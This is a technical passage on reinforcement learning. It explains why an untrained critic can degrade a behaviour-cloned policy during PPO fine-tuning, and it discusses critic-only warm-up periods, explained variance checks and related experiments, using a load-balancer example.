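Consider a single decision between a good action with a reward of 1 and a bad action with a reward of 0. The copy picks the good action with probability 0.95, so its true $V$ is 0.95. Let $b$ be the value that the critic actually predicts. Textbooks call this subtracted value a baseline, which has nothing to do with the default policy. PPO adjusts the good action's logit, the number that the network converts into a probability. The gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to that logit is 0.05 when the copy picks the good action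 and −0.95 when it picks the bad one. Multiplying each by its advantage gives the change from one sample:

| Critic's prediction $b$ | Good action sampled | Bad action sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (correct) | +0.0025 | +0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 3 (too high) | −0.10 | +2.85 | 0.0475 | 0.64 |

The average is the same for any constant $b$:

$$0.95 \times 0.05\,(1-b) + 0.05 \times 0.95\, b = 0.0475$$

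*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a value that is the same for every action cancels out, because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to zero.

The wrong prediction does more harm in small batches. In a batch of ten decisions, the probability that the copy picks the good action every time is $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60. With $b = 3$, every decision in such a batch appears 2 worse than expected, so the update makes the good action less likely. The other 40 per cent of batches contain at least one bad action, and they raise the good action's probability enough to compensate. Over many small, plain gradient steps, the wrong prediction therefore adds noise and slows learning.

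PPO's clipping can upset this balance, because it stops updates that raise the good action's probability much sooner than updates that lower it. If PPO makes enough passes over each batch to reach the clipping limit with $\epsilon = 0.2$, a batch with only good actions can lower the good action's probability by 20 per cent, from 0.95 to 0.76. A batch that includes a bad action can also lower the bad action's probability by 20 per cent, but that is only from 0.05 to 0.04, so the good action's probability rises only to 0.96. On average, one batch lowers the good action's probability from 0.95 to 0.84. Real runs usually stop well before these limits, which makes the effect smaller. If the critic's prediction were correct, every batch would raise the good action's probability.

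Many PPO implementations reduce the problem by normalising the advantages: they subtract the batch average and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any error that is the same for every decision. If all ten actions in a batch are good, every normalised advantage is zero and the actor doesn't change. If nine are good and one is bad, the normalised advantages are +0.33 for each good action and −3 for the bad one, whatever constant the critic predicted.

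Normalising advantages does not remove critic errors that vary by state. Suppose half the load balancer's batch comes from quiet periods, with returns near −10, and half from busy periods, with returns near −1,000. An untrained critic predicts 0 for both. After normalisation, decisions in quiet periods have advantages close to +1 and those in busy periods close to −1, regardless of which servers the copied policy chose. If a better choice in a busy period would have improved the return by 20, it would have raised the normalised advantage by only 0.04. The updates therefore discourage almost everything the copied policy does in busy periods, including the correct choices it learned from the default policy.

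In principle, this error also averages out because it depends only on the state. But the correction depends on the rare occasions when the copied policy tries another server, and clipping limits their effect. An accurate critic would predict −10 and −1,000, leaving only the differences between choices.

### Bias from the critic's own predictions

So far the advantage has used the whole observed return. PPO usually replaces part of the return with the critic's predictions, to reduce noise. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, write the standard estimate as

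$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\delta$ is the critic's prediction error at each step, and the setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on observed rewards. Let $e(s)$ be the amount by which the critic overestimates the value of state $s$. Substituting it into the formula shows that the error in $\hat A_t$ is

$$-\,e(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, e(s_{t+1+l})$$

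The first term cancels on average because it is the same for every action, but the sum does not, because different actions lead to different later states. If the critic overestimates the states that follow a bad action, that action looks good in every batch, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the sum but makes the estimate noisier.

With the common settings $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that overestimates the value of the next state alone by 100 raises the estimated advantage by about 5, but one that overestimates every later state by 100 raises it by about 83. Long-lasting errors are the more serious risk on a load balancer, because one bad decision near overload can keep the system in unfamiliar states for a long time.

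The critic also learns from its own predictions, so its early errors can persist. In PPO, the training target for $V(s_t)$ is the estimated advantage plus the critic's previous prediction. DDPG's target relies on the slowly updated copy of the critic, which Lillicrap and colleagues needed to keep the critic from diverging. With their settings, the initial weights still make up 37 per cent of the copy's weights after 1,000 updates. Since the critic's first predictions are close to zero, it at first learns little more than the immediate reward. An action that is penalized only later, such as sending a needless duplicate, then seems to have no penalty.

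### Why wrong advantages lower performance

An exact formula connects advantages to the change in performance. Let $J(\pi)$ now stand for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start of a run, with $\pi$ as the copy and $\pi'$ as the policy after an update. Then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

This is the performance-difference identity. It follows from writing each advantage as the average of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$ and adding up the terms along a run of the new policy. Each $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the one in the next term, which leaves the new policy's total reward minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, the value of the copy at the start.

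In the two-action example, the true advantages are 0.05 for the good action and −0.95 for the bad one. If an update lowers the good action's probability to 0.76, the average advantage is $0.76 \times 0.05 - 0.24 \times 0.95 = -0.19$, which matches the fall in average reward from 0.95 to 0.76.

The identity uses the true advantages, but the learner has only estimates. If every action the new policy takes has a true advantage of zero or more, the new policy can't be worse than the old one. This guarantee doesn't hold for estimated advantages. If each estimate can be wrong by up to $e$, an update is certain to help only when the average estimated advantage under the new policy exceeds $e$. With an untrained critic, $e$ can be as large as the returns.

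Small mistakes also add up over time. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and, in 5 per cent of its decisions, the new policy takes an action with a true advantage of −1, while its other actions have an advantage of zero. The discount weights sum to 100, so the expected return falls by 5.

The average in the formula is over the states that the new policy visits. The data came from the old policy, so the critic's estimates are least reliable in states that the old policy did not visit. PPO's clipping limits this problem but does not remove it. A very good copy is also easy to damage. For an optimal policy, no action has a positive advantage, so by the formula any change can at best leave performance the same.

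### Worse data from a worse policy

An actor that gets worse also changes the data for its next update. Li and colleagues describe this dependence for learners that start from scratch, where a poor policy gathers poor data and poor data gives a poor policy. A cloned policy starts outside this loop, but an untrained critic can push it in. On the load balancer the steps would be:

1. A wrong slope or advantage moves the actor away from the rule's choices.
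2. Queues grow, and the system enters states that are rare in the log.
3. The critic has few examples of these states, so its predictions there are poor.
4. The next updates to the actor depend on those predictions.

At the second step, the extrapolation loop that Wigmore and colleagues described can take over, because the actor has no good examples to follow in these states either. The critic's task is also harder than before, because it has to predict the results of a policy that changes with every update.

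*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) provides evidence for the later part of the loop, where a change in the actor's behaviour can ruin the critic. The experiments continued behaviour cloning during online training after discarding the original demonstrations, so the actor kept imitating its own recent behaviour. Its actions lost their variety, and in a navigation task it stayed within an ever smaller area. The critic then had too little variety in its data, and value learning failed. The collapse began with the cloning, not with an untrained critic, and stopping the cloning prevented it.

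The loop does not always continue. In the one-state example, an actor that drifts to $a = 1.5$ receives a reward of −0.25. The critic then learns that larger actions are worse, and its slope brings the actor back. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses "unlearning" for a drop in performance from which the policy can recover, and "forgetting" for damage that further training can hardly repair. Recovery is harder in a live system than in the example, because the queues left by past mistakes remain after the actor improves.

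### Other causes of the same drop

An untrained critic is only one possible cause of a fall in performance after cloning. Four other problems can look similar, and training the critic first would not solve all of them.

Excessive exploration noise worsens performance even when the actor's weights are fixed, so the simplest check is to run the copy with frozen weights and its usual noise. If it does worse than the default policy, the cause is the noise or the cloning.

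Noise can also change what the actor learns, as Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*. Their task was to decide every hour which of 51 simulated power plants should run. They cloned a rule that switches on the cheapest plants until capacity is 10 per cent above demand. They pretrained the critic on the rule's results, then trained the policy with PPO for a million steps.

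| Training after cloning | Average number of plants running | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 3.8 per cent |
| Standard PPO | 23.3 | 30.9 per cent |
| Standard PPO without the entropy bonus | 16.8 | 8.8 per cent |
| Conservative PPO | 13.8 | 3.6 per cent |

Standard PPO undid the benefit of cloning despite the pretrained critic. The actor decides separately whether to run each plant, so random exploration sometimes switches off a plant that the system needs. Unmet demand costs $12,533 per megawatt-hour, while a spare plant typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour. Running spare plants is therefore worthwhile during exploration, as an accurate critic would predict, and becomes wasteful only when exploration stops.

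The conservative settings combined smaller steps, a tighter clipping limit and no entropy bonus, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of the noise. To test that, Pramita and O'Sullivan kept conservative settings and added random switching during training. The average number of plants rose from 15.0 without the added noise to between 17.0 and 19.1 with it. The drift in standard PPO continued gradually over the million steps, whereas a random critic can damage the policy in the first few updates.

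Steps that are too large can ruin a policy even when the critic is exact. In the one-state example, suppose the copy is slightly off, at $a = 1.1$, and each update moves the action by 1.5 times the true slope. The action goes to 0.8, then to 1.4, and its distance from the best action doubles every time. A smaller learning rate solves this problem. If the slope is random, a smaller rate only delays the damage, though the delay may be long enough for the critic to learn. The number of updates also matters. *SUF* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) attributes collapse to an excessive shift in the data and restores stability by changing the number of updates for each new piece of data.

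Many designs use the same early layers for the actor and the critic, so that the networks don't have to learn to interpret the inputs twice. Training the critic can then alter the actor. If the return is −1,000 and a new critic predicts 0, the squared error is a million, and the resulting gradient can change the shared layers a great deal. The actor's last layer then receives different inputs from the ones it learned to use, and freezing only that layer doesn't prevent this. Ramrakhya and colleagues also froze the shared layers while they trained the critic, and later trained those layers at the lower of the two networks' learning rates. Engineers can test for the problem by running the actor on a fixed set of logged states before and after training the critic alone, which should produce identical outputs.

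**Excessive pessimism** comes from a critic that has had plenty of training, but of the wrong kind. Offline reinforcement learning tries to improve on a log without testing new actions, so it has to avoid actions that look good only because the log lacks evidence against them. A common method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

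Minimising the conservative penalty lowers the critic's predictions for the learned policy's actions and raises those for the logged actions. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) showed that the predictions can be far below the true return of any real policy. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth −10, but the critic predicts −50. During online training the policy tries another action, worth −20. The critic learns that this action is worth more than −50, so the actor moves towards it even though it is worse than the usual one. The policy keeps getting worse until the critic has also corrected its prediction for the usual action.

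In a simulated robot task, Nakamoto and colleagues saw CQL's predictions jump as soon as online training began. The policy's performance fell, and it recovered during the same period in which the predictions reached the right scale. Their solution, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), replaces $Q(s,a)$ in the first term of the penalty with

$$\max\left(Q(s,a),\ V^{\text{ref}}(s)\right)$$

where $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the log. The penalty then stops lowering a prediction once it reaches that value. If the reference policy is worth −12 in the example, the critic's prediction for the usual action stays near or above −12, and the action worth −20 no longer looks better. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on nine of 11 tasks.

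Calibration does not fully prevent this damage. When Zhou and colleagues continued training on a simulated kitchen task without the original log, CQL's success rate fell to almost zero and did not recover. Cal-QL's success rate also fell at first, and although it recovered, it struggled to improve on its starting level. The cause was again the critic's use of its own predictions. Online training led to states and actions missing from the log, where the predictions were very low, and the training targets spread these low values to the states the policy was visiting.

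A new critic can be better than one inherited from offline training. Li and colleagues compared the two on a small grid with deliberately misleading recorded data, and the new critic stayed closer to the true values throughout online training. Engineers who clone a rule can avoid this problem from the start because their critic only has to predict the results of a policy that is already running. It can learn from observed rewards without a penalty for untested actions.

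## Training the critic while the actor is frozen

An untrained critic can do no damage as long as the actor ignores it. The second step of the schedule therefore trains only the critic. The procedure is short:

```
freeze the actor, including any layers it shares with the critic
repeat:
    act:    run the actor, sampling actions as later training will
    store:  save each state, action, reward and next state
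    fit:    train the critic on most of the stored data
    check:  compare its predictions with returns from the rest
until the critic passes the check
if a time limit comes first: keep the actor frozen and find out why
```

The actor has to sample actions the same way it will later, because a policy's value depends on its exploration noise. In the one-state example, where an action $a$ is worth $-(a-1)^2$, a copy centred on $a = 1$ has an average value of −0.01 with a spread of 0.1, and −0.25 with a spread of 0.5. If the engineers train the critic on a copy without noise and then switch the noise on, the critic's predictions are too high from the first decision. A narrow spread also keeps the critic's data close to the copy's usual behaviour. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robots to insert objects, fixes the spread at about 0.14 during its critic-only period for this reason. With SAC, the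 critic also counts future entropy bonuses, so the entropy weight $\alpha$ should already have the value that later training will use.

### Why a fixed policy is easier to predict

In ordinary actor-critic training, every update to the actor changes the values that the critic is being trained to predict. When the actor is frozen, each state has a single correct value, $V^\pi(s)$, as long as the traffic behaves the same way. PPO normally discards a batch after a few passes because the actor has changed, but batches from a frozen actor remain valid for the critic, so the engineers can keep them all.

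If the critic learns from full returns, the task becomes ordinary regression. For a return $R$ observed after state $s$, the expected squared error of a prediction $V(s)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - V(s))^2 \mid s\right] = \left(V^\pi(s) - V(s)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)$$

The last term is the noise in the returns, which the critic cannot affect, so the error is smallest when the prediction equals the true value. The target does not depend on the critic's mistakes.

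The noise can be large, however. If the rewards are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the full return is $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ times that of a single reward. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the variance is about 50 times as large and the standard deviation about seven times. The alternative is a bootstrapped target, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, which replaces all the later rewards with the critic's prediction. This target is much less noisy, but it includes any error in the critic's prediction for the next state.

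With a fixed policy, repeated updates can remove this error. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard result that an exact bootstrapped update of every state multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing an error of 100 to 0.1 takes about 687 rounds. A neural network trained on a limited sample has no such guarantee, but it often does well. Fujimoto and colleagues trained one on a million steps of data from a fixed controller for each of five simulated robot tasks. With bootstrapped targets from a delayed copy of the critic, as in DDPG, the average error was 11 per cent of the average true value on one task and 3 per cent or less on the others. When the data came from a much noisier version of the controller, the error rose to between 10 and 30 per cent. This is another reason to collect data with the policy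 the critic has to evaluate.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to solve competition mathematics problems, where the only reward comes at the end of a long answer. With PPO's usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, only 0.6 per cent of that reward directly reaches the target for a token 100 places earlier. The rest has to come through the critic's predictions, which are initially wrong. They therefore froze the model and trained its critic with $\lambda = 1$, which makes the target the full return.

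Yuan and colleagues continued to use full returns for the critic once the actor began training, but tried several values of $\lambda$ for the actor's advantages. The model solved 41.3 per cent of the test problems when the actor's $\lambda$ was 0.95 and 29.4 per cent when it was 1. Their explanation is that noise does less harm to the critic's regression than to the actor's updates. A load balancer receives a reward at every step, so its critic needs full returns less than theirs did.

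A compromise is to add up several real rewards before using a prediction. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used three in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*. On robot tasks with a single reward for success, they found that using more than one real reward was important, but using too many could worsen results by adding bias. Their stored data came partly from demonstrations and older versions of the policy, so a long run of rewards reflected choices that the current policy might not make. Data from a frozen actor do not have this problem, so the engineers can use longer runs.

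### How long a full return takes

A load balancer has no last request, so a full return is never complete. The engineers have to cut the sum off after $n$ steps. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the missing part is at most

$$\sum_{l=n}^{\infty} \gamma^l = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the engineers will accept an error of 0.1. They need $100 \times 0.99^n \le 0.1$, which gives

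$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.99} \approx 687$$

At one decision a minute, the first return takes more than 11 hours. At two decisions a second, it takes less than six minutes. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Hamadanian and colleagues chose for their proxy, it takes only 44 decisions, or 22 seconds. (The load balancer's penalties have no fixed limit, so a bound of this kind holds there only if the fallback keeps the queues short.)

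An error of 0.1 is strict when the return can reach 100. Allowing an error of 1 shortens the wait to 458 steps, which is still more than seven and a half hours at one decision a minute.

After the first return, another becomes available every minute, but it shares nearly all its rewards with the one before. A week of decisions gives about 9,400 returns. If the rewards vary independently from minute to minute, averaging those returns estimates the policy's average value no more precisely than averaging 50 independent returns would.

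Bootstrapped targets avoid most of the wait, since each needs only one reward and the next state. The 687 rounds of updates in the previous calculation are passes over stored data, which a computer may finish in minutes. But whichever target is used, a critic trained only on traffic from midnight to noon has no data on the evening peak. The frozen period should therefore cover at least one full traffic cycle, which may be a day or a week.

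The default policy's log can shorten the period when the actor is frozen. If the log includes rewards, it may already contain months of complete returns, from which the critic can learn the default policy's values. These are a good first estimate of the values of an accurate copy that acts with little noise, so training during the frozen period only has to correct the difference.

### Actions that the frozen actor rarely takes

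The frozen actor produces very little data about actions it wouldn't choose itself. This matters much more for a critic that predicts $Q$ than for one that predicts $V$. If the copy always picks server 3 in some state, the critic needs only the results of picking server 3 to learn $V$ there. To learn $Q$, it also needs the results of picking each of the other nine servers. Cevher notes in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* that a deterministic policy leaves many state-action pairs unvisited, so estimating action values requires continual exploration.

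A little randomness does not solve the problem quickly. Suppose the copy picks the rule's server with probability 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine. In 10,000 decisions in similar states, it tries each of the others about 11 times. If the returns have a standard deviation of 200, the average of 11 returns has a standard error of 60, which is far too large to show that one server is better by 20. Reducing the standard error to 10 would take 400 trials of each of the nine servers, or 360,000 decisions.

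The critic's loss would not reveal the problem. An error of 50 in $Q$ for every alternative server adds only 25 to the mean squared error, because the copy picks those servers in 1 per cent of its decisions, while noise in the returns adds 40,000. The critic can therefore fit the data about as well as possible and still rank the alternative servers wrongly.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) showed how serious this can be. Their learner played Atari games and had no separate actor. It predicted $Q$ for each possible action and usually took the action with the highest prediction. Partway through training, they copied the learner and froze the original, which kept playing. The copy kept learning, but only from the original's games. Although it started out as skilled as the original, its performance soon collapsed in all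 but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the test with full returns as the targets. The average prediction error fell as it should, but performance still collapsed, so bootstrapping was not the cause. The predictions were good for the actions that the frozen player usually took and poor for the rare ones. The learner overestimated a few of the rare actions and then chose them. When it started with new random weights instead of the original's, it never did better than random play.

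The collapse was less severe when the frozen player took more random actions. In a related experiment, where neither player was frozen, more training updates on the same data made the second learner worse. Letting it collect 10 to 20 per cent of its training data itself helped substantially, and at 50 per cent the gap between the two players disappeared.

Ostrovski and colleagues' setup is harsher than the schedule for live systems, because their learner could switch immediately to any action with a high predicted value. The schedule keeps the actor fixed during the warm-up, then lets it change slowly while it collects new data. Still, their result suggests that a longer warm-up will not fix a critic that lacks data on the alternatives.

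How much the critic's errors harm the actor once it is unfrozen depends on the algorithm. DDPG and SAC update the actor along the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action, so they can move it directly towards actions that the critic overestimates. PPO needs only $V$ and estimates an action's advantage from what happened after the actor took it, so it gets no evidence about actions the actor never takes. PPO's main risk here is therefore missing real improvements rather than pursuing false ones predicted by the critic.

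The direct remedy is to try more actions during the warm-up. Before any training, Ankile and colleagues ran their frozen policy with uniform random noise added to each action and stored the results. On a live system, this noise can lead to worse decisions. Engineers can limit the harm by adding noise only in quiet periods or only among harmless alternatives, such as the two shortest queues. If they add it only in quiet periods, the critic has no evidence about alternatives in busy periods, so the actor should stay closer to the copy when the system is busy.

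Wagenmaker and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the clone with its demonstrator. If the clone gives an action only a tenth of the demonstrator's probability, it needs ten times as many decisions to try that action as often. When the demonstrator is a rule, perfect coverage by this measure is not enough, because the rule takes only one action in each state and any better action has to come from added noise. Freezing the actor can preserve the variety its policy already has, as *Freeze, Don't Clone* found on seven groups of simulated tasks, but it cannot create more.

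### Residual policy learning

Silver and colleagues used a critic-only period in 2018, in a method called residual policy learning. They did not clone the existing controller $\pi$. They left it in place and trained a network $f_\theta$ to add a correction to its output:

$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

The controller does not depend on the weights $\theta$, so the gradient of the combined policy is just the gradient of the correction. The controller can therefore be any program, including one that reinforcement learning could not adjust. Silver and colleagues also set the last layer of the network to zero, so the correction was initially zero in every state and the combined policy started out identical to the controller. A cloned policy, by contrast, always has some copying error. The method only works when the action is a number. A network can add 12 milliseconds to a timeout,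 but adding 12 to a choice of server is meaningless.

Although the initial policy matched the default policy exactly, the critic still had to be trained. The correction to the default policy was trained with DDPG, but only after a "burn in" period in which the critic was trained alone until its loss fell below a threshold $\beta$. This threshold was set to 1.0 in every experiment and was not tuned.

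The tests covered six simulated robot-arm tasks, each with an imperfect controller. In the first, the controller pushed a block to its target about half the time. With the correction, the success rate reached 90 per cent using roughly a tenth of the data that learning from scratch needed. In a harder task, the robot had to pull a block with a hook using noisy sensor readings. The correction raised the success rate from about 15 to 80 per cent, while learning from scratch almost never succeeded.

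The success rate on the first task fell early in training before it recovered and passed the other methods. Silver and colleagues saw the same pattern in later tasks and attributed it to the critic, which was still poor compared with the actor. A stricter threshold made the drop smaller but did not significantly change the time to convergence, so they kept $\beta$ at 1.0 and left the drop in their results to discuss it. That choice is reasonable for a simulated robot, but on a live system the drop would affect users, and the time to convergence would not reflect it.

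The threshold may also have been very easy to meet. In five of the six tasks, the reward was 1 when the object was at its target and 0 otherwise. If a critic predicts 0 everywhere, its one-step target equals the reward, so its squared error can't exceed 1 and it could meet the threshold before learning anything.

In later work, Ankile and colleagues froze a policy cloned from human demonstrations and trained a correction to it on a real two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. The robot's success rate at moving a woollen ball to a box rose from 14 to 64 per cent after 134 attempts, which took about 15 minutes of robot movement. Its success rate at passing a package from one hand to the other rose from 23 to 64 per cent after 343 attempts. The researchers updated the critic two to eight times for each actor update, with no separate critic-only stage. They note that the corrected policy may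 stay close to the frozen one and fail to find a fundamentally different strategy.

### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed length. *ADEPT* uses 20 training epochs, and the short warm-up that Li and colleagues tested was also fixed in length. This is easy to plan, but a length that suits one system may be too short for another with noisier returns.

Yuan and colleagues tested three lengths with their mathematics model. They trained the critic alone for 50, 100 or 150 steps, and compared the results after the same amount of later training:

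| Critic-only steps | Problems solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6 per cent | 56.7 per cent |
| 100 | 30.1 per cent | 63.3 per cent |
| 150 | 25.1 per cent | 63.6 per cent |

They chose 100 steps and suggest that the critic may start to overfit after that. The evidence that 50 steps was too few is fairly strong, but the evidence against 150 is weak because only the single-attempt score fell. Scores on two other tests, in science and programming, hardly changed.

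A loss threshold, like the one in residual policy learning, responds to the critic's progress, but the right threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 1,000 divides the squared error by a million without making the critic better. Noise in the returns also limits how low the loss can go. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100, the loss against full returns can't stay below 10,000, and a lower threshold would keep the actor frozen indefinitely.

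With bootstrapped targets, the loss has a more serious flaw. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the error in the critic's prediction for state $s$. The average gap between that prediction and its one-step target is

$$\Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The Bellman error is the gap between the critic's prediction and its target, which is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the critic's prediction for the next state. If the critic is too high by 100 in every state and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is too high by 99, so the Bellman error is only 1. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that, for this $\gamma$, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average prediction error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

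Their experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. On a simulated humanoid robot, they compared a critic trained with delayed targets to one trained to minimise the Bellman error directly. The first had a mean squared Bellman error of 45.58 and the second 1.11, yet the first made more accurate predictions, with an average error of 2 per cent instead of 6 per cent. Among critics trained by the same method on the policy's own data, a lower Bellman error did usually mean better predictions. The loss is therefore useful for following one critic's progress, but a threshold from one project has little meaning in another.

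Another rule is to end the warm-up when the critic's loss stops falling. Yuan and colleagues found that this can end it too early, because their critic's loss fell in two stages. It dropped quickly while the predictions reached the right scale, then much more slowly while the critic learned which parts of an answer were worth more. The slow stage had a large effect on the final results.

The load balancer would show the same pattern. In the earlier example, quiet and busy states were equally common and had values of −10 and −1,000. When a critic that starts by predicting 0 learns the average of −505, its mean squared error falls by about 255,000. Learning to tell quiet states from busy ones removes about 245,000 more. If there are also two equally common kinds of busy state whose values differ by 20, learning to tell them apart removes only 50. This last stage would look flat on a graph of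 the loss, although it may be the one that helps the actor improve on the rule.

**Explained variance** compares the critic's errors with the natural variation in the returns:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V(s))}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

A perfect prediction of every return gives 1. A critic that predicts the same value everywhere gives 0, and one whose predictions add more variation than they remove gives a negative number. Changing the scale of the rewards has no effect. (Yuan and colleagues also monitored explained variance, though their instructions call for a "sufficiently low" value, apparently by mistake.)

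Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derived what the sign of this number means. Let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance of the true values across states, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $\sigma_n^2$ the average noise variance in the returns. Then

$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{\sigma_V^2 - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

If explained variance is positive, subtracting the critic's prediction from each return gives less noisy advantages than subtracting the average return. If it is negative, subtracting the average is better.

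Under this formula, a target explained variance such as 0.9 may be impossible. If noise accounts for 70 per cent of the variance, even a perfect critic, with $\sigma_e^2 = 0$, reaches only 0.3. A poor critic can also score highly when some differences between states are very easy to predict. For the load balancer, with a noise variance of 10,000, a critic that distinguishes only between quiet and busy states has an explained variance of 0.96 overall but zero within busy periods. Engineers should therefore calculate explained variance separately for each level of load.

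Adding 500 to every prediction leaves explained variance unchanged, so the engineers also need to check the average error. When the critic predicts $Q$, a high score on the frozen actor's data is almost no evidence that the critic is accurate for actions the actor rarely takes.

For the load balancer, a reasonable rule would be to keep the actor frozen for at least one full traffic cycle. The engineers could then unfreeze it once explained variance is positive at every level of load and has stopped rising on days the critic did not train on. The average error should also be small. This check needs nearly complete returns, so the 11-hour wait applies even if the critic trains on bootstrapped targets.

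### Tests on language-model agents

Pan and colleagues tested whether a poor critic holds back the actor. They used PPO to train language models on two puzzles. In Sokoban, the model pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The main reward is 1, given at the end if the model succeeds.

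On Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 of 500 training steps. During that time, the actor's gradients were unusually large and its success rate was low and unstable. To test whether the critic could cause such problems, random noise was added to the predictions of a fully trained FrozenLake critic. The success rate fell as the noise increased, and it collapsed completely when the noise had a standard deviation of 10, about 20 times the average size of the values.

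Pan and colleagues then tried two ways of protecting the actor from the new critic. In the first, they trained the critic alone for 200 steps. In the second, the actor learned from the start, but used the batch's average return instead of the critic's predictions for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and 25 on FrozenLake, while the critic trained in the background. With either method, the models learned faster and more steadily than with ordinary PPO on both puzzles. They showed this with learning curves and used the same random seed for each comparison, so it is unclear how much the benefit would vary between runs.

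On Sokoban, each training step used 128 attempts at the puzzle, so the 200-step critic-only period took 25,600 attempts in which the actor did not improve. On FrozenLake, 200 steps is as long as an entire ordinary training run. This delay matters less in a live system, because the cloned policy does useful work in the meantime.

Using a batch average avoids the delay, but it suits puzzles better than live traffic. When a model attempts the same puzzle several times, its returns differ only because of its choices and luck. An operator can't repeat a rush hour, and an average over quiet and busy periods would again discourage almost everything the policy does in busy ones.

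Pan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, also called EVPO, that calculates explained variance for each batch. If the result is positive, EVPO uses the critic, and otherwise it uses the batch average. They compared it with PPO, which always uses the critic, and with GRPO, which has no critic and always uses the average. They also included an online shopping task and a set of mathematics problems. The table gives the best success rate that each method reached during training:

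| Task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9 per cent | 31.4 per cent | 15.6 per cent | 60.4 per cent |
| FrozenLake | 13.3 per cent | 61.1 per cent | 23.4 per cent | 68.4 per cent |
| Online shopping | 2.5 per cent | 25.2 per cent | 14.3 per cent | 30.3 per cent |
| Mathematics | 33.2 per cent | 37.3 per cent | 37.9 per cent | 41.6 per cent |

EVPO did best on all four tasks. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at explained variances of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and zero worked best. Their proof that switching never makes the advantages noisier assumes that the true explained variance is known, but a single batch gives only an estimate. The starting models were poor at most of the tasks, so the results show that a better critic speeds up learning but don't show that it protects a policy that already works well.

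On most tasks, EVPO used the critic more as training went on. On FrozenLake, the trend reversed around step 80, when the model stopped improving and the critic became less reliable again. A critic that passes the check while the actor is frozen can therefore fail it later, so engineers should keep measuring explained variance after the actor starts to change.

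## Letting the actor change again

When the warm-up ends, the critic predicts the results of the cloned policy. The first actor update changes the policy and its values slightly, so the critic is then out of date.

Even an improvement in the actor can make the critic's estimates wrong. Suppose the released actor finds better timeouts for quiet periods, so the value of quiet states rises by 100 while the value of busy states hardly changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the old critic's one-step advantage estimate is about 99 too low for any decision that takes the system from a busy state to a quiet one. Until the critic learns the new values, the updates make the actor less likely to choose decisions that end a busy period. The actor also begins to reach states that the frozen policy never visited, for which the critic has no data.

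Zhou and colleagues tested whether freezing a pretrained actor at first would prevent a drop in performance. They trained only the critic on new data for 10,000 or 30,000 steps, then let both learn. Performance on their six simulated tasks still fell once the actor began to change. Their critic came from cautious offline training and their actor resumed at its full learning rate, so a fresh critic and a lower initial learning rate for the actor might have worked better. But Zhou and colleagues argue that no method of this kind can avoid a drop on every task, because in some tasks a tiny change in the action changes the reward completely.

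### A gradual release in simulated houses

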